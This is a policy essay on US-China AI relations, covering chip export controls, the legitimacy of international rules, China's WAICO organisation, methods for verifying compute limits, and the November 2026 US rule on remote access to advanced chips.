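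China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry threatened the talks on AI.

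Xi then went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention chips, and quotes or describes Xi as asking only that the two sides address each other's concerns on trade. China had other interests to protect that week, including a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and its role as host of a large regional summit. It may also have decided to wait until Trump and Xi next meet, due in Miami in December, before retaliating.

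### Did the controls limit the talks?

Supporters of the controls can fairly say that China has kept talking to the United States about AI. The two countries held one round of AI talks in 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 they had a standing dialogue and plans for an incident channel. If new controls made China unwilling to discuss safety at all, the week of the Shenzhen summit would have been an obvious time for it to withdraw.

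The timing of the thaw weakens this argument, though. Before the dialogue resumed in 2026, Washington had reopened sales of the H20, approved the H200, suspended its wider blacklisting rule and agreed to a trade truce. Because relations improved after Washington had relaxed some controls, the improvement is not clear evidence that pressure does no harm. The rule on rented compute is a better test, but it is only a few weeks old.

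The steps China has agreed to also require little of it. An incident channel does not expose any data centre or slow any training run. China even gains from the talks, because they confirm its status as one of "two leading AI powers", as its foreign ministry put it in May. Even if Chinese leaders are happy to accept a hotline while the chip controls are in place, the controls might still lead them to refuse inspectors.

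Critics see the thin results as one of the harms of the controls. Chinese officials complained about chips in Geneva, and asked for looser controls in the same week that they agreed to the incident channel. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. This shows that chips are a real grievance, but not that the grievance has blocked a particular safety measure. Washington has not publicly offered inspections or limits on AI for China to refuse. Trump's opposition to strong regulation would have been an obstacle even without the controls.

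Asia Society's explanation depends much less on chips. It argues that in both countries, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test advanced models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most testing experience, but its agreements with AI companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. In China, responsibility is spread across the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the security services and the armed forces, and none of them is clearly in charge of judging the risks of leading models. Asia Society says that when leaders endorse a dialogue without institutions that have both authority and testing expertise, they get "a channel rather than a process".

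This fits the results of the summits well. It also means the record so far cannot settle the argument about denial. Neither government yet has the staff to inspect the other's AI, so inspections would probably not have been possible by 2026, with or without the chip controls.

### What Chinese experts say about verification

Some prominent Chinese scientists have publicly supported verification. In September 2024, at a meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western scientists called for research into methods that would let countries check AI developers' safety claims, and perhaps one another's. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. At a similar meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and others called for limits on dangerous AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. Chinese researchers also helped write the paper on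 verification by Shih, Song and colleagues.

These experts have mostly discussed how to verify limits, not whether China should accept inspection in return for chips. They do not speak for the government, whose 2026 statements on AI mention dialogue, coordination and human control but not inspectors. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and credits the Beijing summit with making the discussion more pragmatic, but this does not amount to endorsing checks on Chinese data centres.

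The US and China may find it easier to begin with preventing the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China's official framework for AI safety lists this misuse among its concerns, and neither country wants the knowledge needed to build such weapons to spread. Asia Society suggests starting with technical exchanges on these risks. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and Anthropic and the department developed filters whose methods are now being shared with other AI companies. China could test its own models in a similar way, and the two countries could compare methods without entering each other's data centres.

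Secrecy on both sides would hinder even this. Under an executive order of June 2026, the United States is developing a test to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. The test will be classified because its thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do. The United States can hardly ask China to show that Chinese models pass a test it will not publish.

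## Who would accept the rules as legitimate?

A government may obey a rule because it benefits from obeying or because it fears the penalty for refusing. It may also obey because it thinks whoever made the rule had the right to make it. This belief is called legitimacy, and the bargaining model above leaves it out.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) calls an institution normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it does. Governments that believe an institution is legitimate will usually go along with decisions they dislike. If they don't believe it, the institution has to offer incentives or make threats each time.

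One of Buchanan and Keohane's normative tests of legitimacy is the continuing consent of democratic governments, so an AI agency could pass it even if China objected. But passing it would do little to help the agency's inspectors get into Chinese data centres.

### Four sources of legitimacy

Governments may accept a rule-maker's authority on several grounds.

- Consent: the countries bound by the rules agreed to them.
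- Equal application: the rules also bind the countries that wrote them.
- Fair procedure: those affected have a say, hear the reasons for decisions and can appeal.
- Useful results: the rules achieve something that governments value and could not easily get another way.

The table gives rough scores for American chip denial and for an AI treaty with common limits, with the nuclear treaty for comparison.

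| Source | American chip denial | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI treaty with common limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Low: China never agreed, nor did most other countries | High: countries chose to join, though some under pressure | High for members, none for outsiders |
| Equal application | Low: no cap on American compute | Low: five members may keep their weapons | High, if everyone faces the same limits and inspections |
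| Fair procedure | Low: companies can apply for licences, but foreign governments have no vote | Medium: members review the treaty together, but suppliers set export terms among themselves | Depends on who votes |
| Useful results | Mixed: slows Chinese AI but does not limit American AI | High: few members have tried to build a bomb | Unknown until someone tries to verify it |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than 50 years despite its unequal rules, so a regime can survive weakness in one source of legitimacy if it is strong in others. Chip denial is not strong in any of them, at least to countries outside the American alliances.

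A treaty with common limits could also seem unfair to some countries. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, would put the United States and China in charge at first. China might find this fair, but Brazil or Pakistan might see two powers dividing the technology between them.

Americans would have to accept the treaty too. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported. A treaty that allowed Chinese inspectors into Texas would be hard to defend to voters who agree with him.

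### The charge of nuclear apartheid

The best-known attack on the fairness of the nuclear treaty came from India. Jaswant Singh, who was advising the prime minister and soon became foreign minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in 1998, a few months after India tested several nuclear devices. The treaty's members had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which Singh thought made the five recognised arsenals permanent. He argued that if nuclear weapons made those five countries safer, nobody could explain why they would not also make India safer. In his view, either every country should disarm or all had an equal right to security.

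This grievance probably did not cause the tests. India had first tested a device long before the extension, and had fought wars with both China and Pakistan. The charge of discrimination probably did more to help India justify its bomb than to make it want one. India kept strict controls on its own nuclear exports even while rejecting the treaty.

India's later choices also suggest that it objected mainly to its own exclusion. It accepted the 2008 exemption and applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that India has since signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. China similarly stopped denouncing the nuclear treaty and joined it as one of the privileged five.

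Other developing countries complained for decades that the suppliers were running a cartel, and Iran still does. Almost all of them stayed in the treaty anyway. Their resentment seems to have had more effect on whether they accepted additional inspections. In 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA adopted a voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Brazil refused to sign, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

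Brazil also had commercial reasons. In 2004 it would not let inspectors see all of the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant, because it wanted to protect the design. Nobody can say how much of its refusal came from principle, but Brazil's case is a more useful warning than India's because an AI agreement would probably need inspections at least as intrusive as those in the Additional Protocol.

### What third countries object to

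In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. At the same session, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". He feared that a few countries would set the pace of frontier AI development while restrictions held everyone else back, and called this a new form of "gatekeeping" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

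Dar wanted humans to restrict the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. His complaint was about who decides the rules, and he wanted all countries to help write them under the UN. Pakistan is hardly neutral, since China has supplied it with missiles and reactors, but governments with fewer ties to Beijing have made similar demands.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had too little part in making. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. Most of this is a complaint about procedure, and giving these countries a role in writing the rules might partly answer it without any transfer of chips.

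The countries through which chips may reach China have a more immediate stake. Xinhua reported that in November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. Singapore's government had told parliament in 2025 that it enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones, although it would not condone companies using Singapore to evade them. That year, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud under Singapore's own law over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

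Malaysia went further in July 2025 and required a permit for anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips. This may have been an attempt to avoid restrictions that Washington was then considering on Malaysia itself, but if so, it did not work for long. Brazil and Indonesia are subject to the November rule too, and both had signed up four months earlier to a new AI organisation led by China, as Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records.

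### China's rival organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Vietnam, Iran and others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. China was the first to ratify the agreement and was still getting the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

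China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, adds that WAICO is supposed to widen access to AI, promote safe systems, align technical standards, help different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. Neither description mentions inspections or limits on training.

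China has not promised the members any compute. According to the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), at the conference that followed the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Divided equally among 125 developing countries, the training places come to eight per country per year.

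China has little compute to spare. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported that its premier, Li Qiang, has called the short supply of computing power and chips a bottleneck, and Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. China can offer models that anyone may download, but running them takes chips too. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released during the conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s, which would cost over half a million dollars at 2025 prices. A poor member of WAICO would get the model for free but would still have to find the hardware, quite possibly from an American company.

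Commenting on the conference in DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks WAICO will appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to take rules from institutions they did not build. But Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to set up such organisations have not been very successful, and was waiting for a broader range of countries to join WAICO.

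WAICO would score well on consent, but it has barely been tested on equal application because it has not yet asked its members to do anything difficult. Its claim to speak for the world is also disputable. Dar praised WAICO and asked for universal forums under the UN in the same speech. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system.

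### Obeying rules without respecting them

Sceptics can point out that states often obey rules they resent. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure, whatever it thought of the non-proliferation treaty. Malaysia introduced its chip permits although it had no say in the American controls. If threats are enough to make states comply, Washington may not need them to accept its rules as legitimate.

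Threats work best, however, when the country making them can see whether others comply, and Washington may struggle to tell whether a foreign customs service is checking cargo carefully. Suppose smugglers can send chips through any of five countries, and that careful checks stop 60% of the chips while cursory checks stop 10%. If all five countries check carefully, 40% of the chips get through. If one switches to cursory checks, the smugglers send their chips through that country and 90% get through.

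Licences for exports to the five countries partly avoid this problem, because they let American officials stop a chip before it leaves the supplier. An inclusive regime would also have to track Chinese chips, which those licences could not stop. If Huawei begins to export chips in large numbers, customs officers in Malaysia or Brazil would have to report or stop shipments that Washington has little power over. Third countries' belief in the rules would matter most here, and they would be more likely to help enforce a treaty they had helped to write.

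Defenders of the controls also argue, largely correctly, that restricting dual-use goods is ordinary state practice. Since 2004, the UN Security Council has required every country to control exports that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. China has had a general export control law since 2020, and its rare-earth rules of October 2025 covered foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese material. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models. When Xi tells other countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, they may reasonably ask whether China would do the same.

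But the right to refuse a sale does not include a right to other countries' cooperation. The United States does not need China's approval to keep chips from China, just as China does not need American approval to withhold gallium. The United States needs a much stronger justification to ask Singapore to police a third party's cargo or to ask China to open a data centre full of Huawei chips, because ordinary practice does not entitle a supplier to either.

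### Explaining inspectors in Beijing

China's leaders would have to persuade their own security services and ministries to accept inspectors, though they would not have to win a vote. They might also have to explain the decision to a public that learns at school about the nineteenth-century unequal treaties. In the 1990s they avoided much of this by keeping the agreement on visits to American computers secret. Regular inspections of China's own chips at dozens of sites would be much harder to keep secret.

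Suppose an official in Beijing has to argue for letting foreign inspectors into the data centre in Guizhou. If the inspections are a condition of buying American chips, the official can only say that the chips are worth the intrusion, and the security services can reply that Huawei will soon make better ones. If the United States accepts the same inspections, the official can also say that Chinese inspectors will be going to Texas, an argument that stays just as strong as Chinese chips improve.

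The official could also quote Xi. Arcesati writes that the Shanghai speech contained Xi's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI. An agreement that guarded against this would serve an aim the leadership has already announced. But Arcesati also notes that Chinese policy uses "control" in several senses, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. An opponent of inspections could quote the same speech and argue that AI is not under China's control if foreigners can enter the buildings where it runs.

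## What could inspectors check on chips that China owns?

Inspectors could learn roughly how many chips China has, and who owns most of them, without going near the hardware. To find out what the chips are computing, they would need visits, records or devices attached to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. An agreement needs both, because a country could report most of its data centres accurately and still hide one.

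The table lists five methods, starting with the least intrusive. The readiness ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assesses 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it could show | What China would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | How many declared chips there are and who holds them | Its total compute and where it is | Possible soon |
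| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | The movements of its chips | Possible soon |
| On-site inspection | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Hardware, layout and security of the site | Possible now |
| Training records that inspectors partly re-run | That a declared training run happened as described | Data, methods and models, unless the checks are sealed off | Needs research |
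| Programmable chip guarantees | That a chip kept to agreed limits | Little information, but some control over the chip | Needs research |

### Registers and location checks

A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This is practical because few factories make such chips. Labels can be forged, so some researchers want to identify each chip by tiny random differences from manufacturing. That method needs more work.

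The hardest part is the first count of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Many chips in China are smuggled, and their owners would probably want an amnesty before declaring them.

In a location check, a trusted server times how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

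Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur secretly sends its chips to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would then take at least 25 milliseconds. The company could delay replies to make a chip seem further away, but it couldn't make the chip seem nearer, because replies can't travel faster than light. To cheat, it would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server.

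*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page by supporters of the American bill of that name, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

Location checks are much better at showing that a chip is outside China than at monitoring one inside it. At an accuracy of 80 kilometres, they could not distinguish a declared data centre in Guizhou from an undeclared one nearby. Inspectors would also need servers in China that they trusted, and the checks would not show what a chip was computing.

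### Inspecting the building

Inspectors could visit data centres now without new technology. They could compare serial numbers with the register, check that the power supply and cooling fit the declared number of chips, and look for undeclared cables. They could also confirm that a data centre was switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort, because someone can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

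Measurements of power use and network traffic would give inspectors some idea of what a running data centre was doing. In one set of tests, software that analysed such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises training as other work, for example by adding pointless calculations to change the pattern of power use.

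*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then gradually replace some of their visits with tamper-resistant features in the chips. According to the draft, its checks could leak sensitive information.

### Re-running part of a training run

Training records would let inspectors check a run after it had finished. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy with the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

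Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them to conceal forbidden training data. Inspectors who re-ran 60 random intervals would repeat 0.6% of the computation and have a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified interval. The run of 10²⁶ operations takes 20,000 chips a little over six months, and 1,000 chips of the same kind could do this checking in about three weeks.

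This is harder in practice because the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, which a developer might exploit. The saved copies are also the developer's most valuable secrets. One solution is to run the checks on a separate group of chips that both governments guard, so that inspectors learn only whether the records match. Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters as an unsolved problem.

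Accurate records of one run do not rule out a second run on the same chips, so inspectors would also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If a data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months and its owner declared only 6 × 10²⁵, the other 40% would be either idle time or hidden work. Power meters could help distinguish the two, since busy chips use more electricity. However, chips rarely run at full speed even on declared work, and nobody can yet predict accurately how busy they should be, so a small hidden run might go undetected.

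### Programmable chip guarantees

The most ambitious method would use the hardware itself to enforce the rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would seal a second, secure processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, count operations and block any computation that broke the rules, such as a training run above an agreed limit. If someone tried to open the case, the system could permanently disable the chip.

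Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse emphasise that the processor could do all this locally, without reporting to a foreign regulator. China might therefore reveal less than it would to on-site inspectors. But an agreed number of governments would have to approve any change to the rules, so China would be giving other governments a say in what its chips can do.

Nobody has shown that FlexHEG would withstand a determined government, or published a measurement of how much the second processor would slow the chip. Estimates of the time needed differ.

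- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects one to three years to add secure processors to existing chips or servers. It allows two to five years for new chips, including the time to replace most of the old ones.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years for the chips to become widespread.

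The shorter estimate for replacing old chips is plausible if the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, because chips made in the next two years would supply about 84% of it by the end of that period. A developer could still use the old chips for hidden training runs, so inspectors would have to keep track of those chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to check where exported AI chips are. As drafted, it would let them use inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Supporters say the companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

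Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster said the company had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

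A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The bill's supporters say that it forbids kill switches, but the clause they quote only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause would not stop Nvidia from adding a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one later.

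The bill has recently come much closer to becoming law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's renewed interest to a scandal at Nvidia. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

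Of the other two bills in the group, one would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the other would further restrict chipmaking tools. If the package passes, China will first encounter location checks as part of an effort to keep chips away from it, which could make it less willing to accept them under a later agreement.

Chinese officials already regard such features as possible backdoors, as their summons to Nvidia in 2025 showed. Supporters of the bill reply that the software would be transparent, under the owner's control and unable to see what a chip was computing. This is a good answer to the charge of spying, but not to the worry about future updates. And FlexHEG would include an off switch, so China would need to know exactly who could use it.

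### Hardware that both sides can check

One remedy is to publish the design. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want FlexHEG to be fully open-source, so that Chinese engineers could look for hidden functions themselves. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it. Someone could alter a few transistors during manufacturing or swap a part when packaging the chip. According to a survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers can take chips apart and scan them, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scan to a published design as another open problem.

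The two countries could also develop the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification may be one of the more suitable areas for joint research between rivals, but warns that either side could hide a backdoor in shared equipment. In their Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements.

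Another precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The country being overflown could inspect a visiting aircraft before it took off, or supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use. Monitoring equipment for data centres could follow the same principle. For example, China could build 100 power meters to an agreed design, and American inspectors could choose 20 at random to take apart before installing the rest. If China had rigged ten of the 100, the inspectors would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

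Cankaya and colleagues go further and try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. They would put a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world.

1. The device calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but any change to the data would change it.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. A passive splitter copies the light signal carrying the hashes, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
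3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner takes the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the records. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false records. The device would also randomise small details such as the timing of messages, because the owner could otherwise use them to smuggle out information.

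Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap and quick compared with redesigning AI chips, but the proposal is only a design. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out over the cables, but it would not prevent the computation itself. Guards or cameras would still be needed to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk or installed a hidden transmitter.

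### Huawei chips and hidden stocks

China could build location checks or FlexHEG into Huawei's Ascend chips too. American inspectors would then have to trust security features designed by a Chinese company, just as China would have to trust American ones. Devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors, are more promising because they don't depend on the chip's maker being honest. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit both to existing chips.

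New Chinese chips would be harder to count than Nvidia's. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the small number of suppliers to make tracking feasible, but Huawei increasingly uses Chinese factories. Inspectors would need access to those factories as well, or China would have to stop production at any they could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

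Finding chips that China had already hidden would be harder still. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that software trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in a test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

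Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If China tried to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find a site that satellites missed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but the programmes' success would depend on how many people knew about the site and how loyal those people were.

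How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. If 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty estimates, larger hidden sites would take:

| Hidden chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days |

With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough that satellites would have a good chance of spotting them. A limit of 10²⁴ might be safer if everyone obeyed it, but it would be much easier to break in secret, because inspectors would also have to find sites that look like ordinary buildings. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so even a loose limit would have to fall over time.

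### Destroying chips instead

A much simpler agreement would have both countries destroy a share of their chips. Inspectors would need to check that the chips worked, record their serial numbers and watch a machine crush them. Nobody would have to trust a security feature or reveal a training method. The agreement would have to measure the share in total processing performance, because otherwise each country would hand over its oldest chips.

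The total stock would still be uncertain, and this matters more as the cuts get deeper. Suppose the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100, a ratio close to Epoch AI's estimate, but China hides 10 of its units. The table shows what each country would have left after the cuts.

| Share of declared compute destroyed | United States | China, including hidden compute | American advantage |
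|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 100 | 7 to 1 |
| 50% | 350 | 55 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 70 | 19 | 3.7 to 1 |

A modest cut could therefore work despite some cheating, but under a 90% cut the same cheating would leave China with almost twice as much compute as the agreement intended. China would have the same worry about hidden American chips.

The two governments might also disagree about what was fair. Destroying the same percentage of each country's chips would preserve the American lead, while a ceiling of 50 units each would require the United States to destroy 650 and China only 50. Either way, both countries would lose chips that could have done useful and harmless work.

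The losses would also be temporary if factories kept running. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world would normally add compute equal to half its existing stock in a little over five months. Destroying half of all chips would therefore set total compute back by less than a year unless the agreement also limited production. To check that limit, inspectors would need access to chip factories in both Taiwan and China.

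## Could China rent computing power under conditions?

Checking a data centre in Guizhou is difficult partly because the chips are in China and belong to a Chinese company. Renting avoids both problems. The chips stay in another country, and their owner knows how many each customer is using and can cut a customer off. Until November 2026, Chinese companies rented American chips abroad with few conditions. The US government now requires a licence for large rentals and could attach conditions to those licences.

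### What the owner of a chip can see

A supplier that has sold chips to China can refuse to sell more, but it cannot get those chips back. An owner that rents chips out keeps control of them throughout their working life and, as Amodei pointed out, can end the service immediately.

The owner can also use its bills to calculate the largest training run a customer could have kept secret. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a customer billed for a million chip-hours cannot have done more than about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice that on 8-bit numbers. Even the 8-bit figure is only 7% of 10²⁶. Getting the same information about chips that China owns would require meters or inspectors.

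How much a cloud company can see of a customer's work depends on the service. Some companies run a model for the customer and can read its inputs and outputs. Others rent out bare machines, on which the customer installs its own software and can encrypt its files. A customer with valuable secrets has good reason to prefer bare machines.

### Renting in South-East Asia

American rules already required a licence to send the best chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary abroad. A Chinese company therefore could not build its own Nvidia data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could lawfully rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote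 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Other companies built businesses on this gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, based in Singapore, built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. At $400,000 for a server with eight B300s, each billion dollars would buy the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

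The company renting out the chips was not always independent of its customer. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). In an arrangement like this, the data centre's owner sees the electricity bill but not the workloads, which are visible to the operator. An operator that depends on one Chinese customer for its income has little reason to report anything suspicious.

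### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls to cover which company uses a chip as well as where the chip is located. Its main terms follow.

- Customers: suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places, and so does indirect access.
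- Threshold: the licence requirement applies above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Later changes: a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence too.
- Existing rentals: data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.
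- Review: officials decide each application case by case.
- Exemption: commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users, need no licence under this part of the rule.
- Five more countries: suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must be done monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

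Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs, so about 760 H100s, at 15,824 each, or about 300 of the newer B300s would reach the threshold. That many H100s and their cooling draw about 1 megawatt, which is small for a data centre. The H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about 15 days to perform 10²⁴, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow in one training run.

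A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten data centres. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The company could therefore use ten separate sites to answer users' questions or run small experiments without a licence, but if it joined them for one large training run, they would probably count as linked.

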